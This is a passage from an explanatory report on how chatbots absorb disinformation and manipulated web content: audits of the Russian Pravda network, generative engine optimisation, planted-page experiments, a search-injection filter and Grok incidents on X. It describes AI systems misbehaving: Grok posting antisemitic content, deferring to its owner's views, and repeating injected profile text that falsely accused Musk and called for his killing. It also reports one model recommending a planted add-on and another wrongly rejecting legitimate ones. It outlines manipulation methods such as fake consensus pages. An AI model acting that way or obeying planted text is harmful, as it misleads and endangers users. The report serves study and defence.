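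The audits also scored cautious answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. The academics counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the claim. Twenty answers cited Pravda and mentioned "conflicting reports" or called the claim unverified. Counting these as supporting disinformation would have raised the academics' rate to about 10 percent. The researchers did not classify answers without a Pravda link in this way, so there may have been more cautious answers like these.

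Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots repeated together with claims that they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do not fully support that charge, because an answer that rebutted a claim counted as a debunk even when it listed Pravda among its sources. The critics have a stronger case on transparency. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, and the critics report that it refused to share them with journalists. It now offers prompts and examples on request. NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some users arrive with an agenda. This is a fair reason to include such prompts, but it does little to justify combining all three prompt types in a single headline figure.

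### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think that the Pravda citations come from data voids, a concept from research on search engines. If no reputable outlet has written about weapons laboratories in Armenia, a chatbot that searches for the topic will find whatever Pravda has copied. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda on all kinds of questions. All 34 citations came in answers about narrow claims rather than the three well-known ones.

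This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 416 answers. The 34 citations came from only five questions, and Copilot supplied 28 of them, often citing the same source every time it was asked the same question. Even if obscurity made no difference, five questions picked at random from the 13 would all be narrow about one time in five. The researchers call their study preliminary and acknowledge that the small sample limits it.

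Their test also depends on what successful grooming would look like. Flooding the web with falsehoods would work best on subjects that nobody else covers, and somebody doing it would not expect to outrank the BBC on whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine. Citations confined to narrow questions therefore fit both explanations. An invented event starts as such a subject, because reporters have no reason to write about it until the story spreads. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes voids and deliberate grooming as operating side by side.

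According to the researchers, Pravda does not appear to target data voids. It copies and translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This weakens the case that the network is a precise operation against chatbots, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will still fill many voids.

NewsGuard had itself blamed data voids before the Pravda report. In an October 2024 commentary, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, argued that unreliable sites are often the only news sources the models can reach. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells AI companies a regularly updated list of sites involved in foreign influence operations. The academics declared no competing interests.

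Neither explanation accounts for most of the false answers in the academics' audit. Judging from the published percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, and it never cited a Pravda site. ChatGPT gave three more, also without citing one. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made these answers up, because the audit found no invented web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes. The chatbots may have drawn on unreliable pages without citing them, or too readily repeated what the question suggested.

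What companies should do depends partly on which of the two explanations is right. Blocking Pravda takes little effort, but NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and that the original Russian sources would remain available. This is a sound objection to relying on a blocklist. The availability of the original sources also suggests that Pravda may add little to what chatbots could find elsewhere. If voids are the main problem, it would help more if reputable outlets published on neglected subjects and chatbots told users when they had found only one doubtful source.

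### Audits from 2026

The newest audits differ somewhat from both earlier series. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated these claims more than 28 percent of the time. The claims were not specific to Pravda, so the figure does not show whether the network has gained or lost influence.

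Huo ran a test for the American broadcaster NPR with NewsGuard's help in July 2026. It covered 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and put each to six chatbots with web access as one neutral and one leading question. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, although NPR counted muddled answers as failures. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise. Earlier chatbots did much worse on the Truth Social claim, but that was a different claim, and NPR's test included no malign prompts. NewsGuard had also fact-checked all the narratives before the test, so some of the data voids may have closed by then.

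Huo also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused the failures, but obscure questions would produce the same pattern because they leave a chatbot with little else to cite. According to a working paper that Huo describes, AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce, which fits the view that both conditions matter.

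Other figures from this year look more alarming but measure different things. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and told them to cite their sources. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 percent of answers, but it was counting citations, not false statements. Pravda was among the most-cited sources, but so was Al Jazeera.

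The British think tank Demos tested how chatbots handled claims from a single Russian outlet, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6 percent of the answers from five models endorsed the outlet's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was sanctioned, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT. Demos thinks propagandists could borrow techniques from firms that tune web pages for AI search, but it does not accuse those firms of working for Russia.

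English-language tests probably understate the problem in other languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50 percent in Russian and Chinese, though they counted refusals to answer as failures. One likely reason is that state media supplies more of the available text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data used for language models in Uyghur. It also found that chatbots' answers differed more between languages when the chatbots retrieved state media aimed at foreign audiences.

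### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking the same chatbot the same questions on the same day and changing only what its search tool is allowed to return.

| Search setting | What a change in false answers would mean |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | The baseline for comparison |
| Pravda sites blocked | A fall would mean that Pravda itself makes a difference |
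| Pravda and the outlets it copies blocked | A further fall would mean that the claims also arrive by other routes |
| One reliable rebuttal added | A fall would mean that the lack of good material matters |
| Search turned off | False answers that remain come from training or from the wording of the question |

The questions should come from a random sample of recent Pravda articles, since both audits used hand-picked claims. Before asking them, the researchers would record how much reliable coverage each claim had received. They would report results for neutral and leading questions separately, publish every prompt and name each chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic already let developers block chosen sites, so outsiders could run much of this test, although the developer tools may not behave exactly like the public chatbots.

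NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes a test in which NewsGuard restricted a model to publishers it considered reliable and supplied its own debunks when a question matched a known falsehood. The test cannot isolate Pravda's effect because the first filter removed every unreliable publisher, not only Pravda. NewsGuard also sells the data used in both filters.

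To test the training route, researchers would need two copies of an open model that were identical except that one had Pravda pages in its training data. They could then question both with search turned off, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese media. Finding out what the network's owners intended would take internal documents or testimony from someone who worked on the network, since none of these experiments would reveal it.

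## Pages written to steer AI search answers

A seller or prankster can change a chatbot's answer with a single web page rather than a network of 150 websites. In 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain did so with a page of ordinary text about himself.

### The hot dog test

Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event he made up. He listed some invented reporters below himself, along with some real ones who had given permission. He got the idea from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting web pages to rank highly in search results. She had told him that companies were doing the same thing in earnest.

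Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google repeated his text almost word for word in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search page. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. It may have evaluated the page more accurately, or it may not have found it yet.

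Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later tried the question, AI Overviews answered that no prominent tech journalist was known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, called Germain's title fake. This is weak evidence that the companies had fixed the problem, because by then the chatbots could also find news articles explaining the hoax. Germain had planted a second false ranking, of traffic police who hula-hoop. When a Scientific American journalist searched for it while interviewing Germain, AI Overviews described the invented officers as real.

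The trick does not always work. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. Germain thinks his BBC article and several blog posts strengthened his claim, even though the article said the claim was false. His original page had no such competition because it filled a data void.

AI Overviews had already embarrassed Google in 2024 by presenting a joke as real advice and recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza. Nobody had planted the joke to sell anything. Germain also found commercial cases, including a brand of cannabis gummies that AI answers described as free from side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts were taken from the companies' own press releases.

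### Clear writing and deception

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or arranging web pages so that AI search answers cite or favour them. Much of it is harmless. For example, a manufacturer that states a product's price and dimensions plainly near the top of the page makes them easier for both chatbots and customers to find. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) proposes a GEO method whose instructions for rewriting a page forbid invented quotations, invented sources and numbers that nobody can verify.

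An honest writer can follow that rule, but a search engine cannot easily enforce it because an invented statistic looks like a real one. The rule also doesn't cover pages that mislead without stating anything false, such as a "best payroll software" list whose author sells the top-ranked product without saying so.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, describes how a page can get a chatbot to recommend it by matching what people ask for. If people ask for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a chatbot is likely to recommend a shop whose page claims to sell exactly that, whether or not it does. Conventional SEO treats this kind of matching as good practice, so a search company might have to check whether the claim is true to flag the dishonest cases.

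Search systems can detect the style of GEO, but doing so can penalise honest pages too. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, took ten relevant pages for each question and had GEO software rewrite one of them without changing its facts. Five language models used the rewritten page as a source in 50 percent of answers, and a filter for unnatural text made no difference. The researchers then trained a ranking model to push rewritten pages down and gave the language models written advice on choosing sources. Together, these cut the figure to 6 percent with almost no loss of answer quality. But the rewritten pages were as accurate as the originals, so the ranking model had learned to penalise a way of writing, and it might do the same to a truthful company that hired a good editor.

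Some styles of rewriting are also hard to detect. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), a language model judge caught about three-quarters of pages with added quotations or statistics, at a setting that wrongly flagged 6 percent of untouched pages. It caught only 10 percent of pages rewritten to sound authoritative.

### A network for hire

The most detailed evidence on commercial GEO comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a GEO firm to publish two articles about a fictitious company. Starting from the two accounts that posted the articles, they searched for others promoting the same clients and kept those whose posting looked coordinated. The resulting network had 3,755 accounts on three publishing platforms. On Bilibili, the main platform, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles could hardly have been meant for subscribers. In 2025, more than half of the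 promotional articles from the network's main Bilibili accounts ranked or recommended products, up from 16 percent in 2024.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network's clients were paying to promote. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20 percent if it includes copies on other sites and every page that names the client, some of which will be genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest share of pages written by network accounts, at 18 percent. ChatGPT cited no pages by known network accounts, but 16 percent of its cited pages met the broader definition. These shares don't apply to AI answers in general, because the researchers chose questions whose answers the network was trying to influence.

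It is less certain that the articles changed the recommendations. In a second set of questions about 14 clients, the assistants named the client in 52 percent of answers and the category's leading brand in 68 percent. Clients that had published more were not named more often, and some may have been named because they really were popular. The wording of the answers is more informative. The network had promoted one client, a bicycle brand, as the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", and Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

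An experiment can show whether a chatbot recommends a product because of a planted page or because the product is already popular. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) inserted fabricated pages into real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They then counted how often 13 models recommended the product or service the pages promoted.

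| What the researchers planted | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the search snippet but not on the page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

So fake evidence in plain view worked far better than hidden commands. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most susceptible model, one planted page succeeded 39 percent of the time, two different pages 55 percent and three 77 percent. Repeating a single page made almost no difference. These results would explain why a GEO firm wants many accounts that seem unconnected. The percentages apply only once the search has returned the planted pages, which a real seller would first have to achieve.

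Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product in the main test. But in a separate test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, it was too suspicious and wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases with no planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini handled those ten cases well, but when the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, it recommended the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.

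### How common self-promotion is

Outside China, most measurements come from companies that sell marketing tools or advice. *Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) examined 232,000 citations of "best of" software lists by six AI search products between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11 percent were to lists in which the publisher recommended its own product. The rate was 3.6 percent for ChatGPT and just over 10 percent for both Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. The share across all AI search answers must be much lower than the one in ten citations Wells describes, because the sample appears to contain only popular lists, in a field known for self-promotion.

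A larger number seems to be a misunderstanding. Germain told Scientific American that in something like 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cites a company's own list that ranks the company first. The likely source is *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), a study of 26,283 source URLs by the SEO company Ahrefs. According to Stan Ventures, almost 44 percent of the pages in that study were "best" lists of every kind, including independent ones.

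Wells found no sign that the chatbots were filtering out self-promotion over the three months. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT's citations of lists in general fell by 30 percent from December to January. Both findings can be true if ChatGPT cited fewer lists but the same proportion were self-promotional.

A citation may not help the company that wrote the page, either. Lily Ray reports in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google's AI answers may cite a company's list and then recommend the competitors named in it. Ahrefs published 34 self-promotional pages of its own, checked 9,886 chatbot answers, and used its conclusion as the title of its report, *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires*.

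### Google's spam rules

On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policies to state that they cover AI answers in its search engine. The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google called the change a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it added no new rules. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change to the BBC investigation.

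Most of the practices Google lists are techniques for ranking higher, such as showing search engines different text from what people see, hiding text, stuffing a page with keywords, buying links, or mass-producing pages of little value. Much of the Chinese network's output would probably break the rule against mass-produced pages. Germain's page, a single original article in plain view, matches none of the listed practices. Google could still act against it if someone noticed that the contest never took place, because its general definition of spam covers deceiving users and it reserves the right to punish spam it has not listed.

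The rules also allow some of the pages behind Germain's commercial examples. Google prohibits outsiders from placing articles on a respected site mainly to benefit from its search ranking, but it lists press release services as acceptable under that rule.

Spam filtering seems to protect AI answers fairly well when sellers rely on classic SEO tricks. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the findings, the search stage removed pages that used these tricks, but text aimed at the language model still worked.

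### SearchInject

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, used spam signals to filter out pages with planted instructions before they reached the model. Five of the six researchers work at Google. The team assumed an attacker who controls a page's title, text and metadata and knows roughly what users will ask, but cannot revise the page after seeing how the filter responds.

The filter examines up to 100 search results in order and gives each a risk score between 0 and 1:

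*s* = σ(*b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*)

Here *r* is the page's relevance to the query, *a* measures signs of search spam such as repeated keywords, and *i* measures how much the text resembles an instruction. The products *ar* and *ir* let *a* and *i* count differently on a highly relevant page. Training sets *b* and the β weights, and σ converts the total to a score from 0 to 1. The filter withholds any page that scores above 0.974 and moves down the list until it has ten pages for the model. The researchers chose that threshold to catch as many planted pages as possible while withholding no more than 0.5 percent of clean ones in a calibration set.

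They tested the filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 questions. For each question, they built four planted pages: one with a stuffed title, one that opened with a summary tailored to the query, one that copied a relevant abstract, and one with search terms hidden in its metadata. With BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, the planted page reached the model in 1,129 of 1,200 cases without the filter and 190 with it. The filter also gave reductions of about 83 percent with two other search methods. Pages with tailored summaries got past the filter most often, in 21 to 23 percent of cases.

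The filter wrongly withheld about 0.6 percent of clean pages. If those errors were spread evenly, about one in 17 sets of ten results would lose a legitimate page, though the next page down would replace it. The filter could also repeatedly withhold pages from the same publisher, which an average would not show.

The researchers also ran the spam and instruction signals separately. Ranking quality in this table is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a search places relevant pages near the top, and it averaged 0.47 without a filter.

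| Filter | Planted pages reaching the model | Loss of ranking quality on clean searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | none |
| Spam signals only | 14% | 0.111 |
| Instruction signals only | 42% | 0.007 |
| Combined | 15% | 0.001 |

Filtering on spam signals alone stopped most planted pages but lowered ranking quality by nearly a quarter, apparently because many good pages also repeat the words of the query. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not set the filters to be equally strict, but it suggests that the combined filter can spare good pages because it also looks for instructions. A page like Germain's contains a false claim but no instructions, so a filter of this kind would have to rely on the spam signals.

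The filter's protection is unproven even against planted instructions. In a follow-up with two small models, the researchers confirmed no case in which a model obeyed the planted text, with or without the filter, so they could not measure any reduction in successful attacks. They also did not test attackers who adapt, as the Chinese GEO network did after a national television broadcast exposed such rankings in March 2026. On Bilibili, the share of the network's promotional articles with titles promising a ranking fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while other formats grew.

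Tang and colleagues therefore recommend judging the accounts behind the pages, because those accounts kept posting about the same client in the same weeks even after the format changed. An assistant could then count a hundred coordinated articles as one source. That would weaken the false consensus that worked so well in the experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues, but it would not have stopped Germain, who needed only one article on his own website.

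## Grok and the posts it reads on X

Germain had to publish a web page and wait for search engines to find it, but on the social network X, anyone can give text directly to the chatbot Grok by posting it in a thread and tagging Grok. Elon Musk owns X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. In July 2025, Grok failed in three ways that involved text from X or the web, and in August 2026 users found a fourth.

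### A chatbot inside public threads

In March 2025, X began letting users tag Grok in posts and replies, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. A user who doubts a post can reply with "@grok is this real?", and the model reads the question along with earlier posts in the thread. X's help page explains that Grok can then decide whether to search public posts and the web. Grok posts its answer publicly in the same thread. It still worked this way in November 2026, when *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined sexualised images that Grok had made of people without their consent.

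In an X thread, unlike in a private chat with one user, strangers may have written most of the conversation, so the model has untrusted content in its context before it searches for anything.

In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. That week was unusually busy. Their hourly average for mid-August to mid-November equals about 3.9 million posts a week. Grok answered roughly 62 percent of the posts. In a sample of 41,735 exchanges, 51 percent involved a search for information and 22 percent a fact-check. About half took place deep in a thread, where users were more likely to be arguing.

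The median Grok reply had only 20 views after two days, while the median post that started a thread had 39,304. But the mean reply had 147 views, and Grok posted about 314,000 replies a day, so its replies together would have drawn roughly 46 million views a day.

Each of Grok's replies is also a post that Grok may read later. When the next person tags it in the same thread, the conversation already contains its earlier answer. Grok can also search X for posts from its own account, and Mei and colleagues saw users quote old Grok replies to win arguments. A mistake in one reply can therefore appear to be evidence in a later conversation.

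### The replies of 8 July 2025

On 8 July 2025, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot of a video. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok linked her to an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Grok gave her name as Cindy Steinberg and added "that surname? Every damn time", a phrase that neo-Nazis use to blame Jews. Gizmodo could not immediately confirm the name, according to a passage quoted in a blog post by Gruber (2025). Czopek (2025) writes in PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the remark about the children came from a troll account using the name Steinberg.

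When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok recommended Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI froze Grok's X account that evening but left its private chat running. Poland said it would report the company to the European Commission, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

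xAI apologised at the end of that week, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed up for 16 hours. It left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", even extremist ones. The update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI ran experiments, including some with parts of the instructions removed, and blamed three lines:

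- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response".
- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize being engaging over its "core values". The line about tone also made it follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that Grok's new instructions told it to assume that opinions from X users and the media are biased.

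### Posts or instructions

Musk had first blamed the users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the reply about Hitler, since the question came from antisemites looking for such an answer, but not the reply about Steinberg, where the user had only asked who the woman was.

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. He pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, no earlier post in the thread had been bigoted, and Grok persisted while several users objected.

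In his example, the bigotry did not come from the thread, but Grok may have found hateful posts by searching. It could also have learned the phrase about surnames in training, which partly used posts from X. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found that the responses included a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

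The timing suggests that the old instructions caused the posts Grok later disowned. Extremists were posting on X before 7 July and after 8 July, but the instructions were live for only 16 hours. They were removed at about 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. in New York), which is when, according to Czopek's timeline, the Grok account began to disown its earlier posts.

But other factors complicate this before-and-after comparison. The first offensive replies may have attracted people who wanted to provoke more. xAI had also changed its published system prompt a day or so before the update. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI told Grok in the new version to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. This published change was probably not enough by itself to cause the outburst, because the revised prompt still encouraged politically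 incorrect claims only if evidence supported them, and the problems that xAI reported over the next few days were different.

Instructions can nevertheless shift Grok's answers without any hostile posts. The New York Times asked Grok 41 questions from a research organisation under system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok would not say under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The test measured ordinary political slant, though, which is much less extreme than praise for Hitler.

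In May 2025, Grok responded to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court had rejected. xAI traced this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The thread about baseball gave Grok no reason to raise the subject, so the instructions alone were enough to cause the response.

On xAI's account, the harm on 8 July needed both the posts and the instructions, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. The posts did not have to contain any commands, because xAI had already instructed the model to copy their tone. The phrase "susceptible to existing X user posts" is therefore accurate, but it makes the failure sound more like an attack than it was. Although xAI could not control what extremists wrote, it could have tested its instructions on a few hateful threads before the update went live.

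xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is harder to accept in full. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the content had to come from the posts or the model's training, and that training also failed to make the model refuse.

Critics doubted that the episode was just a software fault. The Decoder called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and blamed Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the chatbot. *No Grok No*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats the episode as the third and worst in a series, and jokes that three escalating incidents amount to "enemy action". The incidents show that xAI repeatedly let harmful instructions reach the public, but not that anyone at the company wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

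Grok attributed its antisemitic remarks to "Elon's recent tweaks" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. The post is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation of its own behavior from whatever it has read.

### A surname taken from a meme

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Within days, users found that it could give its surname as Hitler. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when somebody asked for one. The search picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

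An older model had produced the name, people had repeated it as a joke, and the new model found the joke when it searched for facts about itself. This time, the model did not need an instruction to copy anyone's tone. The question also falls into an unusual kind of data void, because Grok has no surname and even a reliable author cannot supply a correct one.

xAI added an instruction that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that Grok should avoid searching in these cases. It later appended the words "even when asked". The fix suits this subject because xAI can tell the model directly what it is. A chatbot cannot do without outside sources when the question is about yesterday's news.

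### Searching for the owner's opinion

Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025, *Grok*) bought an account to check reports of this and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. On 11 July, he asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. The chatbot's displayed trace showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched Musk's X account for posts about the conflict. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

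The behaviour was not consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches, ignored the request for one word and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that other users saw Grok look up Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango. The problem was real, but these examples are too few to show how often it occurred.

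xAI did not appear to have told Grok to consult Musk. Grok would show its system prompt to anyone who asked, and Willison found no mention of Musk in it. The prompt's instruction for controversial questions was to search for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok had inferred whom to consult from the fact that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI.

Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should find out what the company or Musk had said and agree with them. xAI may have read Willison's guess first, so its explanation is not fully independent confirmation. Still, the explanation accounts for the effect of changing "do you" to "should one", since only a "do you" question is about Grok's own opinion.

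Musk had really written the retrieved posts, so there was no reason for a spam or propaganda filter to remove them. Grok's mistake was to treat one man's opinions as the answer to a question he had not been asked. A reader who saw only the word "Israel" could not have known where it came from.

xAI at first added a note to the system prompt explaining that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. On 15 July, it added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such an instruction could not guarantee that the behaviour would stop.

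Grok has since both praised and criticised its owner, Elon Musk. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* recounts how the chatbot praised Musk so extravagantly that he blamed "adversarial prompting". *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, November 2026) describes it publicly criticising Musk over the company he keeps. Single posts are weak evidence of whether Grok usually defers to Musk. To find out, researchers would have to ask it the same opinion questions many times and record its searches.

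### What the published prompts reveal

xAI has been more open than many companies about its system prompts, mostly in response to trouble. In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning and discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee and said that the company had reversed the change. After the "white genocide" replies in May, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

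Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for what happened on 8 July, appears nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI published on GitHub. xAI had described the restored instructions as "deprecated", so they may have been older than the published history. Either way, nobody reading the GitHub page on 8 July could have known what instructions Grok was following. Willison recommended that the page update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on GitHub, still keeps a public collection of prompts there for its chat assistant and the @grok account.

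Even a complete set would not show what Grok had read before it replied. When Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts, outsiders identified the behaviour almost immediately from the trace in its private chat. xAI named the instructions it blamed for Grok's behaviour on 8 July, but outsiders could not see which posts Grok had retrieved. A list of the posts Grok retrieved for each reply would have settled much of the argument between xAI and Johnston.

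### Text from users' profiles

In August 2026, users got Grok to post a false claim that Musk watches child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. An IBTimes UK report dates the posts to 11 August. A later IBTimes UK article, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), reported that the chatbot was repeating inflammatory text from users' profiles. The users had written the statements into their own profiles, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Futurism report.

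When somebody asked for an explanation, Grok called the episode a prompt injection and the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it. It was right about the accusation, but "prompt injection" fits only loosely, because the users who called on Grok seem to have planted the words themselves, as a statement for it to repeat. The posts harmed Musk and anyone who took them for Grok's own findings.

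The trick puts the offensive accusation in the user's profile, so the post that makes the request can look harmless. X's help page lists display names and profile descriptions among the data that it may share with xAI to personalise Grok's answers, so profile text is a normal part of what the chatbot may read. A screenshot of the reply would show the accusation under Grok's name alone.

None of the July 2025 fixes deals directly with this. They were instructions for Grok to distrust opinions on X, avoid searching for its own identity and think independently of Musk, but here it only had to copy some text. A check on the finished reply would be more useful, because it would apply wherever the words came from. The Grok account announced such a check on 8 July 2025, when it posted that xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", but thirteen months later a call to kill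 a named person still got through. Software could probably learn to catch a threat that explicit. A false accusation is harder to catch, because Grok also has to answer questions about real allegations against public figures, and the wording alone does not show which ones are true.

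## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

X users often ask Grok whether claims are true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that people sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, which also answers when tagged on X. The newest version of their preprint, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren (*Fact-check?*, 2026). An earlier version counted 1,671,841. By comparison, a dataset that Wack and Warren use holds 117,993 English-language fact-check reports that 39 professional organisations published over thirty years.

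Some of the requests are jokes or jabs. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026 and used a language model to classify them. The model labeled 24 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of posts that users had asked about. They then calculated how often a bot's verdict matched a fact-checker's, and how often the fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other.

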